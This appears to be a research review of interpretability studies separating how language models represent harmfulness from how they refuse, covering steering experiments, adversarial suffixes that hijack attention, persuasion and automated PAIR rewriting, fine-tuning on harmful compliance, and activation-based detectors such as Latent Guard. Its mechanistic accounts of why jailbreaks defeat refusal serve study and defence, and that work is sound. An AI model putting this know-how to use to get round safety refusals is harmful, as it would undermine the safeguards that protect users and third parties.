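Δ_harmful = (1/L) × Σ [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)], at the last instruction token

Δ_refuse = (1/L) × Σ [cos(h, μ_refused) − cos(h, μ_accepted)], at the post-instruction tokens

The sum runs over the layers, each with its own h and centres. Suppose a model had only two layers. In the first, a request has a similarity of 0.70 with the harmful centre and 0.60 with the harmless one, a difference of +0.10. In the second, the similarities are 0.55 and 0.60, a difference of −0.05. The harmfulness score is the average of the two differences, +0.025, so the request narrowly counts as harmful even though the second layer's difference is negative.

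For the ordinary requests in Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together. The refused harmless requests had clearly negative harmfulness scores, as one would expect if something superficial, such as an alarming word, had triggered the refusals. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still had positive harmfulness scores. Others did not, and the model may never have represented these requests as harmful, even though the benchmark's creators considered them so.

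Zhao and colleagues call these scores the model's "beliefs", though a score alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. They later applied the same scores to jailbreak prompts and used the harmfulness score to build Latent Guard, a detector of harmful requests.

### Two directions that both cause refusals

Zhao and colleagues first tested for causal effects by steering. They added each direction to the activations of harmless requests, one layer at a time, and counted refusals.

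In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, at layer 9. The refusal direction reached 100%, at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. The researchers speculate that a model considers harmfulness when deciding whether to refuse, but that the harmfulness signal is sometimes not enough by itself to cause a refusal.

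In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and requests that it accepted averaged −0.14. The overlap between the two directions is therefore small, but probably more than chance.

These refusal rates, including the 94% and 100%, measure how often responses contain refusal wording. They come from the same kind of phrase matching that Arditi and colleagues used, which also counts an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, found phrase matching less reliable for models that reason before they answer. None of Zhao and colleagues' three models does this, so the problem is probably smaller here.

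The harmfulness direction might be just another of the many vectors that cause refusals, or it might make the model treat the request as harmful and therefore refuse. Both explanations predict more refusals, so counting refusals can't distinguish them.

### Asking whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task they call reply inversion. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Models usually refuse harmful requests and agree to harmless ones. This task should reverse that pattern, with harmful requests leading to a word of agreement and harmless ones to "No", which resembles a refusal.

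If a direction represents harm, adding it to a harmless request should change the reply from "No" to "Certainly". If it only makes refusal words more likely, the reply should stay "No". The table shows the results for Qwen2.

| Request | Reply without steering | Steering | Reply with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Towards harmfulness | Increasingly "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Towards refusal | Mostly still "No" |
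| Harmless | "No" | Away from refusal | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from harmfulness | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from refusal | Still "Certainly" |

The second and last rows are the strongest evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm. If it did, adding it to a harmless request should have produced "Certainly", and subtracting it from a harmful one should have produced "No". The third row fits the idea that the direction affects the wording of the reply, since subtracting it made agreement more likely even though the request was harmless. Similar patterns appeared with other wordings of the question and in the other models.

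The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the post-instruction tokens, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. This difference in position makes the harmfulness result more convincing, because a change to the request's tokens can affect the reply only through later tokens that attend to them. It also makes the refusal result harder to interpret, because the researchers steered the question's tokens too.

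The task also changes what "refusal" means, because a model that says "No" to a question about harm has answered it, while a real refusal would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues have acknowledged this in discussing the work, saying that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that it may produce refusal words more directly than it produces a decision to decline. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because the models sometimes ignored it and responded to the original request.

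An attempt to repeat the experiment on newer models had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), an independent preprint, reports that steering along a harmfulness direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in a first attempt on Llama-3.1-8B. A second attempt on the Llama model matched the size of the steering vectors and included random directions for comparison. In that attempt, the harmfulness direction changed no replies, and its slight effect was towards "safe". These results support a separate effect of the harmfulness direction in a second Qwen model, but the evidence from the Llama family is weaker than the original paper suggests.

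### Different directions for different harms

The harmfulness direction is an average over many kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category in CatQA, a set of harmful questions labelled by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Joad and colleagues likewise found that the refusal directions for hate speech and for crimes are almost the same.

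The effect of steering also depended on the category of harm. In the reply-inversion task, the researchers steered requests about hate, harassment and violence away from harmfulness, which should make the model answer "No". The directions from the same category and from adult content produced "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and the average over all categories did so 52% of the time.

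A low reading on an averaged direction could therefore mean that the model registers a kind of harm that the average represents poorly. This could matter when researchers compare jailbreaks tested on different sets of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that the categories of harm were further apart in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in the older Llama 2, and they suggest more capable models may distinguish more finely between them.

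### After fine-tuning on harmful compliance

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training set, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used. If safety training had taught the models both to recognise harm and to refuse, training them to comply might have erased both.

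This is the paper's clearest case of refusal changing without a matching change in the harmfulness reading, because the researchers caused this themselves and could compare the same model before and after. They conclude that fine-tuning may mainly affect how a model responds, but limit this claim to the narrow kind of fine-tuning they tested. Training on a broader set of examples, or for longer, might also change the harmfulness reading.

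A second result from the same experiment fits the account less well. The researchers took the average activation at the post-instruction tokens for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered, and subtracted the average for harmless requests. Adding this difference to the model's activations still often made it refuse harmless requests, and the effect shrank only slightly as the training set grew. Because the model complied with both groups, the difference should have had little to do with refusal if these tokens reflected only its behaviour. The tokens must therefore retain some information about harm, or some leftover tendency to refuse, after the behaviour has changed.

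One reason fine-tuning might change refusal more easily is that the model learned it later. Reblitz-Richardson tracked OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Near the end of pretraining, the directions that separate moral from neutral text had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to those in the fully pretrained model. The first stage of post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they stayed there afterward. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, so most of it formed during post-training.

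This result comes from one model, and the harmfulness direction lies partly outside the directions for moral content. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that mismatched generalization always leaves the harmfulness reading low.

### Middle layers and late layers

An average over layers can hide large differences between them. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues computed the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The two directions were tightly coupled at layer 12 of 32, around where their similarity peaked. The similarity then fell through the later layers, especially between layers 20 and 28, and the directions were close to orthogonal by layer 27.

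Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction worked best for steering at layer 9 of Llama 3, and their refusal direction at layer 11. Both layers are close to the one where *HARC* finds the two directions most alike in the next version of the model. Part of the 94% refusal rate might therefore come from a component that the two directions share. Llama 2 fits this explanation, because its two directions had little in common on average and the harmfulness direction caused fewer refusals. Removing the shared component from the harmfulness direction before steering would test this.

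In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, the similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with a modest peak in layers 13 to 19 and a sharper rise in layer 28. *HARC* is inconsistent about this model, because its comparison of five model families lists Qwen and Mistral among those whose prompt-side directions are more entangled. Llama and Gemma had the cleanest separation in that comparison, which used one selected layer per model.

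A single model from each family is weak evidence that these differences come from the model families. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 models to measure how much depends on chance. They gave each model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often it failed to refuse each one. Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining runs differed only in their random seed, and to 0.779 when the data differed too. The study measured behaviour, not internal directions, in models with one billion parameters. But if chance in pretraining changes which jailbreaks work on a model, it could also change how the model separates harm from refusal.

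### The two directions come from different tokens

Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from a marker a few tokens later. Two such directions can differ because they represent different concepts, or because activations at the two positions differ in general. Reblitz-Richardson found evidence of the second effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction at the instruction token had a similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction from later in the sequence, but 0.977 with the refusal direction taken at the same token.

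Reblitz-Richardson points out that the second figure is almost inevitable, because at that token the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. Zhao and colleagues' exceptions are therefore more informative than the angle between the directions.

Activations also vary along far fewer directions at the final markers than in the request. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the activations vary along. It would be ten if they varied equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest. The ratio was between about 9 and 15 at the last control token in four models, and above 33 at the content tokens in the three models compared. A direction that separates two groups at the marker has to be mostly a combination of those few directions, while a direction from the request doesn't. Directions from the two positions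 would therefore tend to have low similarity if they were unrelated, and might even if they represented the same concept.

*HARC* partly tests whether position explains the separation, because it also extracts harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. If position were the explanation, the harm direction from the prompt should differ from the harm direction from the answer about as much as it differs from a refusal direction. In Llama at layer 27, each concept's prompt and answer directions were instead aligned, while directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal. In Qwen at the same layer, the similarity between prompt and answer directions was only 0.31 for harm and 0.30 for refusal, while the harm and refusal directions within the answer had a similarity of 0.69. Position could account for much of the separation in Qwen, but it doesn't in the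 late layers of Llama.

### How much of refusal depends on harmfulness

If the two signals are separate but harm normally leads to refusal, changing the harm signal should measurably change the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with pairs of matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly, by patching activations from one request into the other and measuring how far the refusal reading moved. A second swap patched only the harmfulness direction, and a third patched a wider set of directions for moral content. The table shows what share of the full effect each restricted swap reproduced.

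| Model | Harmfulness direction only | Wider set of moral directions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 85% |

In all three models, harmfulness accounts for part of the change in the refusal reading, but the share varies widely. This fits Zhao and colleagues' speculation that the harmfulness signal is sometimes insufficient, and their finding that steering along it caused refusals much more reliably in Llama 3 than in Qwen2. In OLMo-3, about two thirds of the effect came from something other than the harmfulness direction, which the experiment doesn't identify.

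The samples are small, with 42 pairs for OLMo-3 and 19 for Qwen, and the uncertainty range for OLMo-3's moral directions figure is 13% to 41%. The outcome measured is also a refusal reading rather than an actual refusal. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests in a related test, so its refusal reading could change without much change in its answers. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the choice of layer 12 for the Llama figures, and *HARC* finds the harmfulness and refusal directions most alike at about that layer of the same model.

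Llama-3.1-8B also showed the strongest link between refusal and moral judgment. Ablating its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction changed accuracy by only two points. So in at least one widely used model, removing refusal also removes some of the model's ability to tell right from wrong, which would be surprising if the two were fully separate. Zhao and colleagues claim only an existence proof that models encode harmfulness and that researchers can separate it from refusal, and they allow that the two may be interleaved in ways they didn't study.

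## Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually gibberish, that an automated search has optimized to make a model likely to comply when it is added to the end of a harmful request. When Arditi and colleagues compared jailbreaks on HarmBench, suffixes tailored to each request produced harmful answers from two Qwen models about 80% of the time and from three Llama 2 models about a third of the time. Without a jailbreak, the Llama models almost never gave harmful answers.

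Adversarial suffixes seem at first to fit both proposed causes of jailbreaks. They don't resemble anything in a model's safety training, which suggests mismatched generalization. The search for suffixes also favors strings that make the model begin its answer by agreeing, which suggests competing objectives.

An adversarial suffix comes after the request, and attention doesn't pass information to earlier tokens, so the suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens or erase any sign of harm the model computes there. It can only affect what the model computes at the suffix's own tokens, at the template markers that follow, and in the answer.

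### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction, and compared the results with those for 128 harmless requests.

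The similarity was high for the plain harmful requests and stayed high with the random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

To find out why, they looked at attention heads. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For the token being processed, a head divides its attention among the tokens up to that point, using weights that add up to 1. It reads some information from each token and adds the weighted total to the residual stream. Direct feature attribution measures how much one head contributes to a direction by projecting the head's output onto it:

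contribution = a₁(v₁ · r̂) + a₂(v₂ · r̂) + …

Here a₁ is the weight on the first token and v₁ is the head's output if all its weight were on that token. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a harmful request, which gives a projection of 5, and the rest on text that gives 0. It contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4. If a suffix that also gives 0 draws weight away from the request, leaving 0.1 on it, the contribution falls to 0.5, even though the request still carries the same information.

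Something like this seems to happen in Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix, those heads contributed much less, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix. A random suffix had no such effect.

They call this analysis preliminary and acknowledge that it covers one model and one suffix. Because they chose a suffix that worked across many requests, it may show the effect at its strongest. They also observed the shift in attention without intervening on it, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shift caused the drop in the refusal reading.

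### A harm signal that survives the suffix

In the earlier paper *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find the main direction along which Vicuna-13B's activations differed between the two sets. This direction classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a suffix that left the model rejecting only 16% of harmful instructions. They concluded that the model's compliance must have some cause other than a failure to register the harm.

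Arditi and colleagues mention the contrast with their own result, but the two groups measured different things. Zou and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends only on which side of a dividing line each prompt falls, so readings can drop a long way before accuracy changes. Suppose readings average 1 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, and the line is at 2. If a suffix lowers the harmful readings to 2.5, the classifier still gets them right, even though they are now half as far from the harmless average.

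The directions may also represent different concepts, since Arditi and colleagues selected theirs for its effect on refusal, while Zou and colleagues looked for one that separated harmful from harmless instructions. A suffix could then suppress one direction and leave the other nearly intact.

A vector's label is a poor guide to whether it represents harmfulness or refusal. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) built a "harmfulness vector" from activations at the tag that closes the user's turn, one of the positions where Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction. They noticed the overlap and repeated their analysis with a vector averaged over all the tokens.

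Neither group ran a direct test, which would take both measurements on the same model with the same suffixes. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they measured harmfulness and refusal on suffix prompts in the same models, as the discussion of persuasion below describes.

Zou and colleagues offer some causal evidence that the harm signal remains usable. They strengthened activity along their direction by an amount that depended on how the model represented each instruction. Under the suffix, Vicuna then rejected 83% of harmful instructions, up from 16%, and still followed 92% of harmless ones, down from 98%. This result would be unlikely if the suffix had made the model represent harmful instructions as harmless.

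### Over a thousand suffixes

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied suffixes on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each aimed at a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers first blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. When they blocked its influence on the template markers, the jailbreaks consistently failed, even when the researchers forced the answer to open with agreement or with a meaningless token. Blocking its influence on other tokens stopped the jailbreaks only occasionally.

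They also ran the reverse test on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. So the attacks depended on the route from suffix to markers, and the attention outputs at the markers were usually enough to make the model comply. The study of Qwen 1.8B lacked this causal evidence.

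To measure how much of the attention output at the last marker came from the suffix, they used a dominance score:

D = (y_suffix · y_total) / (y_total · y_total)

The vector y_total is everything that attention writes at that token in one layer, and y_suffix is the part from the suffix. If y_total is (4, 0) and y_suffix is (3.6, 1), the score is 14.4 / 16 = 0.9. The scores for all the tokens add up to 1.

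In one example, the harmful request's share began to shrink after layer 7 of Gemma's 26 layers, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Across 30 harmful requests, the optimized suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including random characters, plain sentences, formatting instructions and a known jailbreak that forcefully instructs the model to agree.

Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, so dominance explains only part of why some suffixes work better. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

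Ben-Tov and colleagues then used the finding as a defence. They took the contributions from the user's text to the markers and weakened the 1% with the highest attention weights. They did not need to know which tokens belonged to a suffix. The table shows the effect on 1,500 suffix prompts, which they chose so that about 60% succeeded on each model.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
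|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% |

Scores on MMLU and on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by at most about two points. The attention account therefore extends beyond one model, but the detailed analysis covers only Gemma, and the largest of the three models has eight billion parameters. The dominance score also measures how much a suffix contributes, with little information about what it contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how this relates to the directions that others have found.

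Yeo and colleagues, who had separated harm features from refusal features in Gemma and Llama, examined suffixes one token at a time. The more a suffix suppressed the refusal features, the less additional effect suppressing the harm features had. We would expect this if the suffix had already stopped the harm features from activating the refusal features.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) derived directions from pairs of synthetic stories about opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, rather than from refused requests. It found that, in several models including Qwen3-8B, suffixes shift activations along safety-related directions before the model starts its answer. Steering against this shift suppressed harmful outputs without making the models refuse benign requests more often.

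### Suppressed heads and robust heads

Arditi and colleagues tracked only the heads that contribute most to refusal. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined all heads up to a middle layer in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B and found that attacks affect them unevenly.

Their attacks included optimized suffixes, automated rewriting, and prompts containing many examples of compliance. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only those where the model refused the original request and answered the attacked version. This left 176 pairs of original and attacked requests for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. They pooled all the attack types, so their results describe jailbreaks in general and may not hold for suffixes alone.

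One study estimated how much each attention head contributes to the refusal direction, then compared these contributions across harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful attacks. In Llama 3, 80 heads responded differently to harmful and harmless requests and kept a similar response under attack. Another 21 became weaker under attack, mostly in the earliest layers, while 17 became stronger, mostly in layers 5 to 12. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, as did Llama 3 70B in a small check with 40 pairs.

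Yin and colleagues defined the last two groups by the direction of the change, so finding some heads in each isn't surprising. The counts also depend on the cut-off for their measure of overlap. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the number of suppressed heads in Llama 3 from 7 to 45, though they say the main conclusions hold over this range.

The interventions are better evidence, because interfering with the suppressed heads made both models answer most harmful requests they normally refuse. Interfering with the same number of random heads did so for only 4% of requests in Llama 3 and 10% in Llama 2. Yin and colleagues claim that suppressing these heads is enough to cause a jailbreak, but acknowledge that real attacks may work in other ways.

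They call the activity that survives in the middle layers "robust harmful features", but it's less clear that this activity represents harm. They measured it along the refusal direction, at the end of the instruction. They also traced each head's response to particular tokens. The words of the harmful request had only a slight effect, which was about the same for the suppressed and robust heads. The large difference came from the attack text, which pushed the suppressed heads about 1.5 standard deviations below their level on harmless requests and the robust heads about 1.5 above it.

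The robust heads may therefore be responding to the attack itself. Attaching the same attack text to harmless requests would help test this, but the comparison prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. The surviving activity was also 44% weaker than for plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 28% weaker in Llama 3. Both figures come from averages that ignore sign, so they include activity that pushes against refusal as well as activity that pushes towards it.

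Yin and colleagues also built a detector that reads the heads' activations before the model answers. It uses any head that separates harmful from harmless prompts, not just the robust ones. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both harmful and harmless prompts. A perfect score is 1. The table compares the detector with using the model's own refusals as the detector, first on a HarmBench set that includes suffix attacks and then averaged over ten benchmarks.

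| Model | HarmBench attacks: refusals | HarmBench attacks: detector | Ten benchmarks: refusals | Ten benchmarks: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.832 | 0.797 | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.565 | 0.901 | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.737 | 0.916 | 0.470 | 0.853 |

On Llama 3 8B, the detector did about as well over the ten benchmarks as WildGuard (0.880), a model trained to spot harmful content. The gains for Qwen and Gemma show that the activations contain information about harm that doesn't affect the models' behaviour. On the HarmBench attacks, the gains were much smaller for Llama 3, and on Llama 2 the detector did worse than the model's own refusals. Yin and colleagues identified the robust heads in these two models. The detector also wrongly flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look alarming, although Llama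 3 itself refused 67% of them.

### Unfamiliar text or a pull towards compliance

At least in Qwen 1.8B, the random suffixes are evidence against the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which unfamiliar text alone switches refusal off. They are about as unfamiliar as an optimized suffix, yet the model's refusal reading stayed high. Suffixes also leave the harmful request in plain English, unlike Base64.

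The competing objectives explanation better predicts the readings, since it fits both Zou and colleagues' result in Vicuna and the low refusal reading in Qwen. It also fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, which stopped most of the attacks by weakening the suffix's influence, without adding any information about harm.

The mechanism fits less well with the idea that a suffix works only by strengthening the goal of agreeing. If it did, a forceful instruction to agree should affect the markers similarly, but optimized suffixes contributed far more to them. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested attacks in which the answer already began with agreement. For most suffixes, blocking the suffix's route to the markers still defeated more than 60% of these attacks, so the suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening.

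The suffix may be better described as keeping the heads that trigger refusal from reading the request. That would be mismatched generalization, but it would leave measured harmfulness high and measured refusal low, as competing objectives would also predict. It's also possible that the suffix writes something that actively favours compliance, as the negative contributions that Yin and colleagues found might suggest. Separating the two would require measuring both the size and the direction of what a suffix writes at the markers, using suffix attacks alone.

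## Persuasion and automated rewriting

Persuasion and automated rewriting restate the harmful request in fluent, ordinary language that gives the model some reason to help, whereas an adversarial suffix leaves the request unchanged and adds text after it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, treats persuasion as a separate family. It condenses forty techniques from earlier work into six groups, which include appeals to authority, emotion and urgency.

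Automated rewriting uses one language model to jailbreak another. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacking model rewords the request, a judge scores the target model's response, and the attacker tries again until the target complies. The final prompt contains no gibberish or code, and may contain no alarming words.

### Three kinds of jailbreak, two scores

Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks that use persuasion, optimized suffixes, or adversarial templates (ready-made texts into which an attacker inserts a harmful request). They computed harmfulness and refusal scores for each jailbreak prompt and compared them with the scores of plain harmful requests that the model had refused.

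Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score itself negative, as it would be for a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues say only that both patterns hold "in some cases", but the detector they built from the harmfulness score gives a better idea of how common each is.

### Latent Guard

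Latent Guard uses the harmfulness score as a classifier and flags any request that scores above zero. Zhao and colleagues computed the two centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The detector needs no second model, because it reads activations that the chat model already computes before it starts to answer.

They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, the successor to the Meta classifier that Arditi and colleagues used to score answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly. The attack columns contain only prompts that had jailbroken the model in that row, so Llama Guard's results differ between rows.

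| Model | Detector | Suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
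| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard caught far more of the persuasive prompts than Llama Guard did for every model. It did worse on suffixes for Llama 3, and on templates and plain harmful requests for Qwen2.

Latent Guard's results also show roughly how often each attack turned the harmfulness score negative. They don't exactly match the earlier measurement, because Zhao and colleagues added some examples to the harmful centre for the detector. Persuasion turned the score negative for 58% of the successful prompts on Llama 2, 35% on Llama 3 and 25% on Qwen2, while suffixes did so for at most 9%. So most of the persuasive prompts that succeeded on Llama 3 and Qwen2 still registered as harmful. Templates can also hide harm, and they turned the score negative for nearly half the prompts on Qwen2. This variation between models fits Yeo and colleagues'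 finding that rewriting hid more of the harm in Gemma than in Llama.

The suffix result is stronger evidence than it may seem, because the detector presumably takes its reading at the suffix's last token, where the suffix could have lowered it. The detector isn't given the point where the request ends, so it can't single out the request's own tokens, where a high reading would be unsurprising.

Latent Guard does well on the harmless requests, which matters because a detector that flagged everything would get every harmful prompt right. It does worse on ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real conversations with chatbots. The Llama 2 version flagged 65% of the safe messages as harmful. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught about a third of the unsafe ones, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3.

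Results were similar on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught between 20% and 53% of the unsafe text in each category, while the Llama 2 version caught about 80% or more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly, which would help the detector generalize. But the Llama 2 version also flags two thirds of safe messages, which could also explain why it does well on text that is all unsafe. Its failure on most persuasive prompts is more surprising given how readily it flags other messages.

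### What a missed prompt means

A negative score could mean that the model doesn't represent the harm, or that it does but the score misses it. The second explanation fits the moderation data. When Zhao and colleagues added a few examples from the relevant category to the harmful centre, such as 50 for sexual content, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught over 80% in every category. The activations already contained the information, but the original examples had put the centre in the wrong place. Adding persuasive prompts to the harmful centre might also help, though the detector might then flag persuasive writing in general.

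In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that a model has failed to recognise harm just because a classifier misses it. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of plain harmful requests from two other collections.

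Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests with innocent content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled most of these requests harmful, but their accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the researchers also reworded the requests. They conclude that the classifiers rely on phrasing and trigger words.

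Persuasive rephrasing can remove trigger words, so a classifier that relies on them could miss persuasive prompts even if the model recognised the harm. Latent Guard is probably less vulnerable, since it mostly gives the right answer on harmless requests that contain alarming words. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments also link the harmfulness direction to the model's judgments about harm, but they used plain requests. A more direct test would be to ask the model whether a persuasive prompt could cause harm and compare its reply with the classifier's score.

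### Safety features that other features suppress

A rewritten request could keep a safety feature inactive by containing nothing that activates it, or by activating other features that counteract it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tried to distinguish these cases using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction e, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction d, which it writes to the residual stream.

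Apart from a threshold, a feature's activation is e · x, where x is the residual stream. If another feature writes in a direction that points against e, it lowers this activation. The strength of the link between them is w = d · e, using the other feature's d. Swain and Dutta define suppression as the total over all the active features with a negative link:

γ = |w₁|a₁ + |w₂|a₂ + …

Suppose two features suppress a third, with links of −0.5 and −0.2 and activations of 4 and 10. The total suppression is γ = 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. If a rewrite raises the first activation to 12, γ doubles to 6 + 2 = 8.

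Researchers first looked for features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, and switched each one off. In five models of up to eight billion parameters, between 78% and 100% of the 50 candidate features turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off. The most influential feature, in Gemma-3-4B, did so for 82.5% of the refused prompts it was tested on.

They then used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model complied, and compared the features' activity on the original and rewritten requests. The table summarises ten features in each of the three instruction-tuned models.

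| Model | Features that weakened as suppression rose | Largest fall in activation | Suppression of that feature, relative to the refused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 10 | 80% | 4.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 10 | 60% | 3.2 times |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 of 10 | 33% | 2.3 times |

Of these 30 features, 20 became less active on the rewritten prompts, and suppression increased for 19 of those 20. Suppression increased for only two of the ten features that became more active.

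This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the rewritten request still drove the features as strongly. The residual stream already contains whatever the suppressing features wrote to it, so Swain and Dutta's measure of how strongly a prompt drives a feature already includes the effect of suppression. The prompt's drive and the suppression could both have changed. In the base model Gemma-2-2B, suppression rose at least threefold for all ten features they tested, but only three became less active. They attribute this partly to the base model's tendency to continue text instead of following instructions.

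Swain and Dutta also rank features by multiplying three quantities: how strongly refused prompts drive a feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often switching it off ends a refusal. They report that jailbreaks suppress the highest-ranked features most. But they measure the first two quantities relative to an average, so a feature below average on both still gets a positive score. The feature that weakened most in Gemma-3-4B is one of these. The results for that model also leave out its four highest-ranked features, which are the ones the claim is mainly about.

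The better causal evidence comes from experiments that kept the wording of a refused prompt the same and amplified the features that suppress a given safety feature. At the strongest setting, the safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Amplifying random features from the same layers lowered the activation by 6% and changed 5% of refusals.

The reverse experiment had much less effect. In Gemma-2-2B, returning one feature to its original activation on a rewritten prompt restored the refusal in only 27 of 182 cases. Swain and Dutta infer that refusal depends on several features at once. This is plausible, but it also means they haven't shown that the rewrites worked by suppressing these features.

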